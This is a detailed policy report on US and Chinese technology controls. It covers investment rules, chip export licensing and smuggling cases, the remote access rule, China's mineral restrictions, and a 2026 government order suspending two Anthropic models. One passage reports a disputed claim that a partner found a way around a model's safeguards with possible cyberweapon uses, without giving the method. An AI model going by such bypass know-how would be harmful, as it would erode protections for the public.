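The order that Biden signed in August 2023 required the Treasury to write rules on investment, but did not itself ban any. The rules took effect on 2 January 2025. They cover American investors who buy a stake in, or set up a joint venture with, a company linked to China that works on advanced chips, quantum technology or AI. Whether they apply depends on what the investor knows, or would have learned from a reasonable inquiry, about the company's work.

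The rules ban some deals and require investors to notify the Treasury of others. For AI, they ban investment in a company that develops a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, or a system intended for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use. The threshold is 10^24 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Americans may still invest in a company whose largest model used between 10^23 and 10^25 operations, but they must notify the Treasury within 30 days of completing the deal.

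Chinese AI companies can raise money at home, so a ban on American capital alone would do little. Biden's order also targeted the help that an established American investor can provide, such as advising managers, recruiting staff and introducing a young company to customers and other investors. The rules exempt shares traded on a stock exchange because someone who buys a few shares in a large company gives it no such help. They also leave European and Gulf investors free to take the Americans' place.

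The restrictions originally depended on emergency powers, which a president has to renew every year and can drop at any time. Congress gave them a permanent legal basis in the annual defence law of December 2025. The law also added hypersonic weapons and high-performance computing to the covered fields and gave the Treasury 450 days, until March 2027, to write new regulations. The earlier rules apply until the new ones take effect.

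### Listed companies and their subsidiaries

SMIC was already on the Entity List before 2022. BIS added the memory maker YMTC in December 2022, the chip designers Biren and Moore Threads in October 2023, and 140 organisations, many of them toolmakers, in December 2024. In early 2025 it added the AI developer Zhipu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute. Less than a year earlier, in Seoul, Zhipu had signed a set of international safety commitments for AI companies. The listing committee can add an organisation by majority vote but can remove one only by unanimous vote.

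Listing a company did not automatically cover its subsidiaries, so a listed company could buy through another firm that it owned. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed this at the end of September 2025 with the affiliates rule, which extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed organisations, directly or indirectly (BIS, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2025).

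The rule adds together the shares held by different listed owners. If one listed company owns 30% of a firm and another owns 20%, the firm is restricted because they own 50% in total. The restrictions also pass down a chain of ownership. If a listed company owns half of a second firm, and the second firm owns half of a third, both firms are restricted, even though the listed company's indirect stake in the third is only a quarter. The rule does not cover a firm that is 49% owned by listed organisations. Exporters may also struggle to trace owners through several layers of private companies.

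The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the affiliates rule for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. The rule was due to return automatically on 10 November 2026, but BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). China, in turn, extended the suspension of its export restrictions on 16 American organisations for two months. The Chinese commerce ministry tied that decision to the latest round of trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) also treated the American extension as part of the truce.

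Listed companies can therefore keep buying through unlisted subsidiaries for now. BIS estimated that the first year of the suspension would spare exporters only 245 licence applications. This estimate excludes the work of tracing owners and the sales that companies would have abandoned without applying.

### The control on model weights

A model's parameters, also called weights, are stored in a file that someone can copy in minutes. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model without training it. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration added some models' weights to the export control list as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which otherwise dealt mainly with chip sales worldwide.

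The Bureau of Industry and Security limited the control to advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers do not publish the weights. The threshold was more than 10^26 training operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). At 40% of their theoretical speed, 10,000 H100 chips would take about 290 days to perform that many. A new foreign direct product rule extended the control to some weights produced abroad.

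No company ever had to comply with the rule. It took effect on 13 January 2025, but the main compliance date was 15 May, according to the GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not formally withdraw it until 19 November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also removed the entry for model weights.

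### The order to Anthropic in June 2026

The US government can also control an unlisted item by writing privately to the company that sells it. These letters, which BIS calls "is informed" letters, immediately require the company to get a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the Commerce Department has often used them to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

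On 12 June 2026 the US government sent a letter to Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, about its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were American, so it switched both models off for everyone.

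David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help someone operate a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It supported letting the government block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set by law.

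Commerce relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to what the company called "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers" (Fortune, 2026). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. The German broadcaster DW reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look actively for security risks and address them. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

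The order used export control law but did not specifically target China. The letter cited a regulation on military intelligence users in countries including China and Russia, but the order applied equally to users in Britain or Japan. Anthropic's terms already excluded users in China.

### What it means to treat access as an export

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), law professor Rozenshtein distinguishes between a model's weights, the answers it produces and the ability to use it. The government's legal case differs for each.

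Export law applies most easily to a model's weights. Sending weights abroad is like sending a blueprint, and showing them to a foreign engineer in California can be a deemed export. But Fable's weights stay on Anthropic's servers when people use the model over the internet, so a control on weights alone would affect the company's foreign staff and hardly any customers.

An AI model's answers could also count as exports. US law defines controlled technology to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, so instructions for operating a restricted cyberweapon might qualify. This argument could justify blocking certain answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers.

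The June order went further and treated use of the model as an export, whatever the user asked. Tech Policy Press noted that Commerce's letter relaxing the order still referred to exports and deemed exports. On this view, a German who sends Fable a question from Berlin receives an export from the United States, and one who does so from Boston receives a deemed export to Germany.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this reading is hard to defend. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and BIS said in 2016 that potential access is not enough to count as one. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. If using a model is not a release, Commerce had no authority to restrict foreign users inside the United States. A lawsuit filed on 23 June made a similar argument.

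Commerce could answer that users can extract more than individual replies. In distillation, a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of copying its models' abilities this way. The essay points out that an engineer can sometimes reconstruct ordinary software's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule exempts that version. This is a strong legal point, but distillation may be a much more practical way to copy valuable abilities than reconstructing source code, and the exemption was not written with distillation in mind.

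Rozenshtein adds that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it. Such a law would settle much of the dispute about authority. Enforcement would still be difficult, because providers would need to verify every user's nationality, and a foreign user could borrow an American's account.

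Controls on access also cannot stop people from using a model they have already downloaded. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Foreign customers who lose access to an American model can use open-weight models instead, many of them Chinese. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that overly strict controls encourage buyers to switch and other countries to develop alternatives, even if the substitutes are worse.

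## Licensed sales, smuggling and rented computing power

Chinese companies have continued to use American-designed chips while the controls have been in force. They bought some with the US government's permission, and smugglers brought in others. They also rented time on chips in other countries, which was legal until November 2026 and did not require bringing any hardware into China. The US sharply tightened its policy on licensed sales in April 2025, then loosened it twice before the end of that year. The Trump administration dropped one set of limits on rented computing in May 2025 and introduced another in November 2026.

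### The H20, stopped and released

Nvidia could at first sell the H20 in China without a licence, because the chip fell below both tiers of the 2023 rule. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it now needed one. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed, connection speed or a combination of the two. The 2023 thresholds had not included either speed. The government said it was worried that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion because it had built up stock for Chinese customers that it could not easily sell elsewhere.

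The halt lasted about three months. In July Nvidia said that the government had promised to grant licences, and in August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its rival AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from such chips in China. Officials argued that the H20 was well behind the best American chips and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

Critics objected to putting a price on a security control. They argued that a payment to the US government would not make the H20 safer if the chip strengthened China's armed forces, and that there was little reason to restrict the chip otherwise. The payment also raised a legal problem, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. There was little revenue to share because Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. Nvidia reported H20 sales of only about $50 million in the quarter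 that ended in October 2025.

### The H200 and the January 2026 rule

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if 25% of the proceeds went to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). He and Xi had discussed Chinese purchases of American chips at a summit in South Korea that October. The H200 has nearly seven times the processing power of the H20, which the US government had blocked eight months earlier. The government continued to withhold Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

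Trump called the 25% payment a tariff, and the government found a way to collect it as one. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but the new rule requires a laboratory in the United States to test them before they go to China. The chips therefore enter the United States as imports, which the government can tax.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. It kept the licence requirement but replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exporters who meet certain conditions.

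| Condition | What the exporter has to show |
|---|---|
| Performance ceiling | TPP is below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s |
| Existing product | The chip was already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared |
| Volume cap | The combined TPP of units sent to China and Macau is at most 50% of the combined TPP of the same product shipped to customers for use in the United States |
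| American supply | The sale will not delay any US order or take factory capacity away from chips for US users |
| Testing | An independent American laboratory has checked each shipment |
| Permitted use | No military, intelligence or weapons programme will use the chips, in person or remotely, and no organisation on the Entity List is involved |
| Customer checks | The buyer screens its own customers, secures its site and identifies remote users linked to China, Russia, Iran and certain other places |

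The H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X fall below the ceiling, but the Blackwell chips exceed it. The ceiling also limits memory speed, which the 2022 and 2023 rules did not.

The volume cap applies to each chip model separately. If American customers had bought a million H200s since the chip's launch, Nvidia could send up to half a million to China. A chip designed only for China, as the H20 was, would have no American sales, so Nvidia could not sell it under this rule. But the cap does little to preserve the American lead in total computing power, because the allowance for an older chip does not shrink when American companies move on to better ones.

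The condition on American supply is hard to apply. High-bandwidth memory is scarce, as ABC News notes, and factories that make advanced chips have struggled to keep up with demand. An H200 made for China uses memory and factory time that could have gone into a chip for an American customer. A strict reading of the condition would therefore rule out almost any new production for China during a shortage, but under a looser reading an exporter can comply by showing that no particular American order is late.

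Testing is the most reliable of the safeguards. The laboratory must be based in the United States and have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. It confirms the chips' processing power, memory speed, memory capacity and connection speed, and may test a representative sample instead of every chip. Testing would reveal whether a manufacturer had shipped better chips than it described, but not what happens to them after delivery.

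The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relies mostly on the buyer to screen users. A Chinese cloud company that wants H200s must describe how it will keep military users off them. It must also promise not to share the weights of models trained on the chips with anyone not named in the application without BIS's approval. BIS promises to check exporters' statements by "any methods it deems appropriate", but American officials have long had difficulty inspecting sites in China, and the company that screens customers earns money from each one it accepts.

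The new policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. A Chinese-owned company in Malaysia that wants H200s still faces a presumption of denial. This is probably partly because the testing requirement and the 25% payment both depend on the chips passing through the United States.

### Many approvals, few deliveries

Licences are normally confidential, but on 19 November 2026 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used his legal powers to publish the records for Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. According to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026), BIS had approved 879,868 chips across 21 applications by 11 May, about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million that the two companies had asked to sell. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu.

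The US Defense Department has identified all three companies as having ties to the Chinese military. That finding does not by itself make a company a "military end user" under the export rules, so BIS could approve the sales without breaking its own conditions. But the finding weakens the claim that those conditions keep the chips away from China's armed forces. A company with military ties and a large commercial business can truthfully say that it wants the chips for its commercial business, and outsiders can do little to check that the chips stay there.

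Very few of the approved chips seem to have arrived. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). On 20 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributed this to "a paucity of orders" from Chinese buyers while China tried to develop its own chips (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

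Bessent's remark fits Kessler's figure but is incomplete. Nvidia and AMD would hardly have applied to sell 3.4 million chips if they had expected no customers, and Beijing had again discouraged purchases. Nvidia, defending its shipments as lawful, said that the American review had taken more than half a year and that approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. Those limits may also have kept deliveries low. Bessent had a reason to stress weak demand because he was arguing that the sales needed no further restriction. By then Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China, despite its approvals. The licences show what the US government was willing to let companies sell, but they are a poor measure of how much computing power Chinese companies gained.

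### How much smuggling there is

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the estimate is based on press reports and other public evidence, which covers an unknown share of the trade.

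The Financial Times counted only deals that its reporters could trace through sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people who had direct knowledge of them. It concluded in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after H20 sales stopped. At $34,000 per H100, $1 billion would buy about 29,000 chips, or nearly 120,000 over a year at the same rate. That is close to the think tank's middle estimate, though the two figures cover different years and smuggled chips often cost more than the normal price.

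Court cases provide firmer evidence about individual deals. In December 2025 the US government announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s that they had exported or tried to export. Earlier that year, Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had lied to suppliers about who would use servers worth about $390 million. In such cases a company outside China typically orders the equipment as if for its own use, and intermediaries then send it on with false paperwork.

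The largest American smuggling case began in March 2026 with charges against people connected to Super Micro Computer, a US company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Viviani (2026), in *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case*, valued the case at $2.5 billion. At H100 prices, that would be at most about 74,000 chips. The number is probably far lower, because a server's price covers much more than its AI chips.

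On 8 December prosecutors added a third defendant, Shuwei Shao, a Chinese citizen. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that the defendants diverted servers to China for customers that included Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. Prosecutors say Shao used his own companies to hide the real buyers. According to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), they also allege that the group showed American inspectors "dummy" servers, replicas of machines that had already gone to China. Some of the customers allegedly had ties to the Chinese military.

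Prosecutors have not proved any of this in court. One defendant is awaiting trial and the other two, including Shao, are at large. Neither Nvidia nor Megaspeed is a defendant. If the allegation about the replicas is true, an official who visits a data centre and counts the machines may learn very little without also testing whether they work.

### Megaspeed and Nvidia's testimony

Megaspeed's known business was renting computing power to Chinese firms, which was legal. The allegation is that some of its chips were physically sent to China, which would have needed a licence. The two are hard to tell apart from outside because a Singaporean company with Chinese customers had a lawful reason to order large numbers of advanced chips, so a large order was weak evidence of smuggling.

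US officials were investigating Megaspeed well before the public heard of it. In May 2025, Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for records of its sales to the company, and Nvidia stopped those sales the following month. Nvidia stresses that it did so voluntarily. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Nvidia said Megaspeed had not been on the Entity List and that the government had not sent an "is informed" letter requiring a licence for sales to it.

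This raises questions for both the company and the government. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, asked why the administration had not told Nvidia about its concerns or adopted new rules against smuggling. Bessent had already blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for not blacklisting Megaspeed sooner. In the government's defence, a formal warning can alert a suspect while investigators are still gathering evidence, but each month without one gave Megaspeed more time to buy chips from other suppliers.

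Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered questions from House members in private on 1 December and testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee two days later. His prepared statement for the private session said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed did not divert chips to China. According to Meeks, Huang conceded under oath that day that some Nvidia chips had been diverted there. The committee's Republican majority said he could not recall or did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or what checks it had made.

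Huang was more direct at the Senate hearing, where he said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written testimony, he maintained that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them or would do so (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He wrote only that he "did not believe" Megaspeed was diverting chips, and he promised that Nvidia would continue to investigate.

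Huang's statements are consistent if Nvidia sold chips in good faith to customers who misled it. It is harder to tell how much Nvidia should have known. US export law treats being aware that something is highly probable as knowing it, so a seller cannot protect itself by ignoring warning signs. Nvidia's internal records could show whether it ignored any, and Tim Scott, the Senate committee's chairman, said he would order the company to preserve them.

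Huang also described new precautions. Nvidia has appointed a chief compliance officer, set up a board committee on national security and export controls, and developed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. He added that no company could stop smuggling alone. He is probably right, since Nvidia often sells to server makers, who sell to data centres, so it may never deal with the final user. But Nvidia also profits from sales that turn out to have been diverted, so the government has good reason not to leave the checking to the company.

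### Why renting abroad was legal

A company that rents computing power does not receive the chips. BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity this way fell outside its export rules, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

That made sense in 2009, when renting a server posed little security threat, but it left a large gap for AI training. A Chinese developer that could not legally import an H100 could use thousands of them in Malaysia over the internet and train an equally good model. In his opening statement at the December hearing, Scott cited reports of Chinese developers doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

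Renting has drawbacks for the customer, since the operator can cut off access and the US government can put pressure on the operator or its host country. A developer may also be reluctant to keep its most valuable models on another company's machines. These drawbacks led some American officials to consider renting less harmful than having the chips in China, where US law cannot reach them. Opponents replied that a developer can transfer a finished model out of the data centre in minutes, after which control over the chips no longer matters.

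### The AI Diffusion Rule and the guidance that followed

The Biden administration tried to use a worldwide licensing system to stop China from getting around the controls through third countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere, with exceptions based on how much Washington trusted the destination. A short list of close partners, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could receive chips with few restrictions. Most other countries each had a quota of roughly 50,000 H100s up to 2027, with extra allowances for small orders and approved data centre operators. Sales to China continued to face a presumption of denial.

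For certain sales to the favoured destinations, the rule also required the buyer to promise not to pass the chips on elsewhere or give outsiders access to them through the cloud. For shipments above 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s, the seller had to give BIS the buyer's written promise before the chips left.

Supporters of the rule thought the quotas were the best way to prevent diversion, because smugglers and Chinese companies renting computing power cannot obtain a large cluster in a country that has none. But the quotas also limited friendly governments that had no part in diversion, and those governments could turn to Chinese suppliers. American companies and several partner countries protested, and the Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025.

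Exporters were unsure which rules applied until the Diffusion Rule was formally withdrawn, because it had rewritten earlier controls as well as adding new ones. They were unsure, for example, about the headquarters rule of October 2023, which requires a licence for sales to Chinese-owned companies in other countries. In May 2026, BIS issued guidance restating that this requirement applied, which made it harder for a seller to claim that a Chinese company's Singaporean subsidiary was an ordinary Singaporean customer. The guidance did not address Singaporean-owned companies that bought the chips and rented them to Chinese firms.

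### The remote access rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed that arrangement in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Departments rarely announce that others wrote their regulations, and the wording reflected Bessent's public criticism of Lutnick.

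The rule regulates the chips in the data centre rather than declaring cloud computing to be an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will be used in a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS will review these applications case by case, whereas a Chinese-owned company that wants to own the same chips abroad still faces a presumption of denial.

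"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, which is about 750 H100s or roughly 330 of Nvidia's faster Blackwell chips. The limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one unit, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a cluster between two connected buildings.

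The requirement also applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre in Thailand bought its chips for local customers and later starts renting a significant amount of computing power to a Chinese company, the data centre's owner or operator needs a licence, even if that owner or operator had no part in buying the chips. US export rules can apply even though no hardware moves, because they treat a change in an item's use within a foreign country as a transfer.

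A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers the risk of diversion there unacceptably high. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter export controls on countries that tolerate evasion.

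There are two main exemptions. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent can receive chips in the five countries without this licence if the seller reports the shipments, but the limit on serving Chinese customers still applies. The remote access control exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. BIS said these systems do not pose the same threat to national security.

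| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | The rule takes effect |
| 19 December 2026 | A 30-day allowance ends for certain shipments already on their way |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | The 90-day period ends for data centres that were already providing significant computing to the restricted companies and want to continue |

The legality of older remote access contracts is in dispute. Morrison Foerster called some of BIS's statements about them "significant but contestable". According to Wiley, US export controls did not previously forbid data centres to provide such access. A company that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions would have a strong argument that BIS cannot now treat the company's past conduct as a violation.

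### Likely weak points

The threshold is high enough to allow substantial training runs. At 40% of their theoretical speed, 750 H100s could perform nearly 10^25 training operations in a year. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same processing power as H100s. A cluster just under the limit could repeat that run in about five months. Frontier models of 2026 need far more computing power, so the rule should still prevent a Chinese company from training one in a single foreign data centre without a licence.

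A customer might also rent from several unconnected operators, each below the limit. Training one large model this way would be slow because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Running a finished model is much easier to divide, since each site can answer different users' requests. The part of reinforcement learning in which a model makes many separate attempts at a task is also much easier to divide. The rule is therefore likely to restrict large training runs more than other uses, although BIS intended it to cover both training and running advanced models.

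Enforcement depends heavily on what sellers and operators know about their customers. The rule covers indirect access and requires thorough checks of customers' ownership. But the real user may rent through a reseller, and ownership records in some countries reveal little. Recommender systems are exempt but run on the same kinds of chips as language models, so an operator must either monitor a customer's work or trust the customer's description of it.

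The penalty for existing data centres is also vague. Those that continue without a licence after February "face future export restrictions", which threatens an operator that plans to keep buying Nvidia's chips more than one that already has all it needs. Because the rule depends on an export or a transfer abroad, it does not appear to cover chips that never leave the United States, which would leave Chinese companies free to rent from data centres there.

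BIS can correct some of this after the comment period, for example by lowering the threshold or narrowing the exemption. But Bessent's claim on 20 November that remote access "has been curtailed" was premature, because the rule was one day old and the data centres already serving Chinese customers had almost three months left to apply for a licence.

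## China's export restrictions and other countermeasures

On 17 November 2026, a day after the US Commerce Department issued the remote access rule, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted with it (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning an attempt to apply American law abroad (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*).

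The threat was credible because China had spent more than three years developing ways to retaliate. Its government can withhold minerals that foreign factories need, blacklist foreign companies and shut foreign products out of parts of the Chinese market. It also tells Chinese companies which American chips not to buy.

### The ban on Micron

On 31 March 2023, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, opened a security review of products from Micron, the largest American maker of memory chips. On 21 May the regulator announced that the products posed serious security risks and told operators of critical information infrastructure, such as telecommunications and transport networks, to stop buying them. It did not say what the risks were, so outsiders could not check the finding.

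China could do without Micron's chips because Samsung and SK Hynix make the same kinds of memory, and Chinese manufacturers make some of them too. A ban on Nvidia's chips would have done far more damage to Chinese AI companies at the time. Micron said in June 2023 that about a quarter of its revenue came from customers based in mainland China and Hong Kong, and that about half of this was at risk. Micron could still sell to Chinese makers of phones and cars. In October 2025, news reports said that Micron planned to stop supplying server chips to data centres in China because that business had never recovered.

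### Licences for minerals

China next restricted exports, announcing on 3 July 2023 that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences from 1 August. On 20 October, three days after BIS updated its chip rules, China announced a similar requirement for several types of graphite, which took effect on 1 December. Chinese officials said the measures did not target any country, and the licence requirements applied to exports to all countries, but the timing suggested retaliation.

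The table's figures for gallium, germanium and antimony are for 2023 and come from the consultancy Project Blue, as cited in *China lifts export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to US*.

| Material | Some of its uses | China's share of world supply | Licences required from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Semiconductors, radar | 99% of refined output | August 2023 |
| Germanium | Fibre-optic cables, infrared equipment | Nearly 60% of refined output | August 2023 |
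| Graphite | Battery anodes | About 77% of natural graphite mined; over 90% of refining for batteries | December 2023 |
| Antimony | Flame retardants, ammunition primers | Almost half of mined output | September 2024 |
| Rare earths | Magnets for motors and missiles | About 90% of refining | April 2025, for seven elements |

China's position in gallium and germanium depends more on processing than on geology. Producers recover gallium while refining aluminium ore, and germanium mostly from zinc refining and coal ash, so many countries have the raw material. Low Chinese prices drove most of their producers out of the business. A company resuming production would have to build a plant that could become unprofitable if China relaxed its controls and prices fell.

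To get a licence, an exporter has to tell the commerce ministry who will use the material and for what purpose. The ministry has 45 working days to decide. It can therefore reduce supply by approving applications slowly, without announcing a ban. Chinese officials also learn from the applications which foreign companies depend on which materials.

Chinese customs recorded no exports of gallium or germanium in August 2023, the first month in which exporters needed a licence. Shipments resumed that autumn as the ministry granted licences, but prices kept rising. A kilogram of germanium cost a little over $1,000 at the start of 2023 and nearly $5,000 in September 2025. The controls were probably not the only cause, since demand also grew.

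### The laws behind the restrictions

China restricts exports mainly under the Export Control Law, which took effect on 1 December 2020. The law created a single system for military, nuclear and dual-use exports, which separate regulations had covered before. The law allows the government to act against any country that "abuses" export controls to harm China's security or interests. It also makes foreign organisations and individuals liable for breaking Chinese export rules. Regulations that took effect in December 2024 added detailed procedures for dual-use goods.

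Under this law the commerce ministry keeps a control list of foreign buyers to whom Chinese companies may not sell dual-use goods. It is the closest Chinese equivalent of the US Entity List. The ministry also has an unreliable entity list, created by separate rules in September 2020. It can ban companies on this second list from trading with or investing in China, and bar their staff from entering the country.

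The ministry can put a company on the unreliable entity list for cutting off a Chinese customer in a way that the ministry considers discriminatory or contrary to normal market principles. Multinational companies may therefore risk being listed for obeying a US control. The first companies on the list, in February 2023, were the American arms makers Lockheed Martin and Raytheon, which had little business in China. Being listed two years later hurt Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines, much more, because China then banned imports of its sequencers. In October 2025 the ministry listed TechInsights, the Canadian firm that had found TSMC's silicon inside a Huawei processor.

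China uses these powers in disputes unrelated to chips. In January 2026 it banned dual-use exports to Japan's military after Japan's leader made remarks about Taiwan. According to a bulletin from the Shenzhen Commerce Bureau, the government will also hold people in other countries liable if they pass such goods on to Japanese buyers in breach of the ban.

### The December 2024 ban

China first banned mineral sales specifically to the United States on 3 December 2024, a day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory and expanded the Entity List. China's notice banned all dual-use exports to American military users. It also said that China would in principle refuse to export gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to any American buyer, and would check the final users of graphite more strictly. China also threatened to punish anyone in a third country who passed the materials on.

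The ban had less effect than its wording suggests. Chinese customs data show no direct shipments of gallium or germanium metal to the United States between January and October 2024, before the ban. American buyers were already getting supplies through other countries, and they continued to afterward. Between December 2024 and April 2025, the United States imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico, almost as much as in the previous three years combined. Some of it was very likely Chinese. China therefore has much the same enforcement problem as BIS has with chips, except that antimony is harder to trace than a server.

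The US Geological Survey estimated that a complete ban on gallium and germanium exports could reduce American economic output by $3.4 billion, or roughly 0.01%, with about half of the loss in the semiconductor industry. The indirect trade probably kept the actual loss from China's ban below that estimate. A shortage could still badly affect a company that makes radar or infrared sensors, even if the national loss were small.

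### The rare earth licences of April 2025

The controls on rare earths had much faster effects. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, including dysprosium and terbium, which keep powerful magnets working at high temperatures. On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. The requirement took effect immediately, so foreign buyers had no time to stock up.

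China exported 1,238 tonnes of rare earth magnets in May, 74% less than a year earlier. Only 46 tonnes went to the United States, a fall of 93%. The European price of dysprosium roughly tripled within a month. Magnets are a tiny part of a car's cost, but manufacturers cannot finish a car without them. Ford closed its Explorer plant in Chicago for a week, and Suzuki stopped making its Swift car in Japan.

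The two governments had agreed in Geneva on 12 May to reduce tariffs, and China had promised to suspend its recent countermeasures. American officials soon complained that China was issuing export licences too slowly. At the end of May the Commerce Department stopped sales to China of some aircraft parts and of chip-design software, which comes mostly from American companies. After further talks in London, China approved more magnet exports. These exports recovered to 3,188 tonnes in June, and the United States lifted the software restrictions in early July, about five weeks after imposing them. It had imposed and lifted them largely to get magnets.

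### The October 2025 rules

On 9 October 2025, ten days after BIS issued its affiliates rule for subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, China announced its widest controls so far in six notices. They added five more rare earths and also covered superhard materials, some lithium batteries and graphite anodes, and equipment and know-how for processing rare earths.

One notice also claimed authority over goods that foreigners make and sell outside China. From 1 December 2025, a foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain items to another country in two situations:

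- The item contained listed Chinese rare earth materials worth at least 0.1% of its value.
- The manufacturer had made it with Chinese technology for mining, refining or recycling rare earths, or for making magnets.

A German company could have needed permission from Beijing to sell an American customer a $1,000 magnet containing one dollar's worth of Chinese dysprosium.

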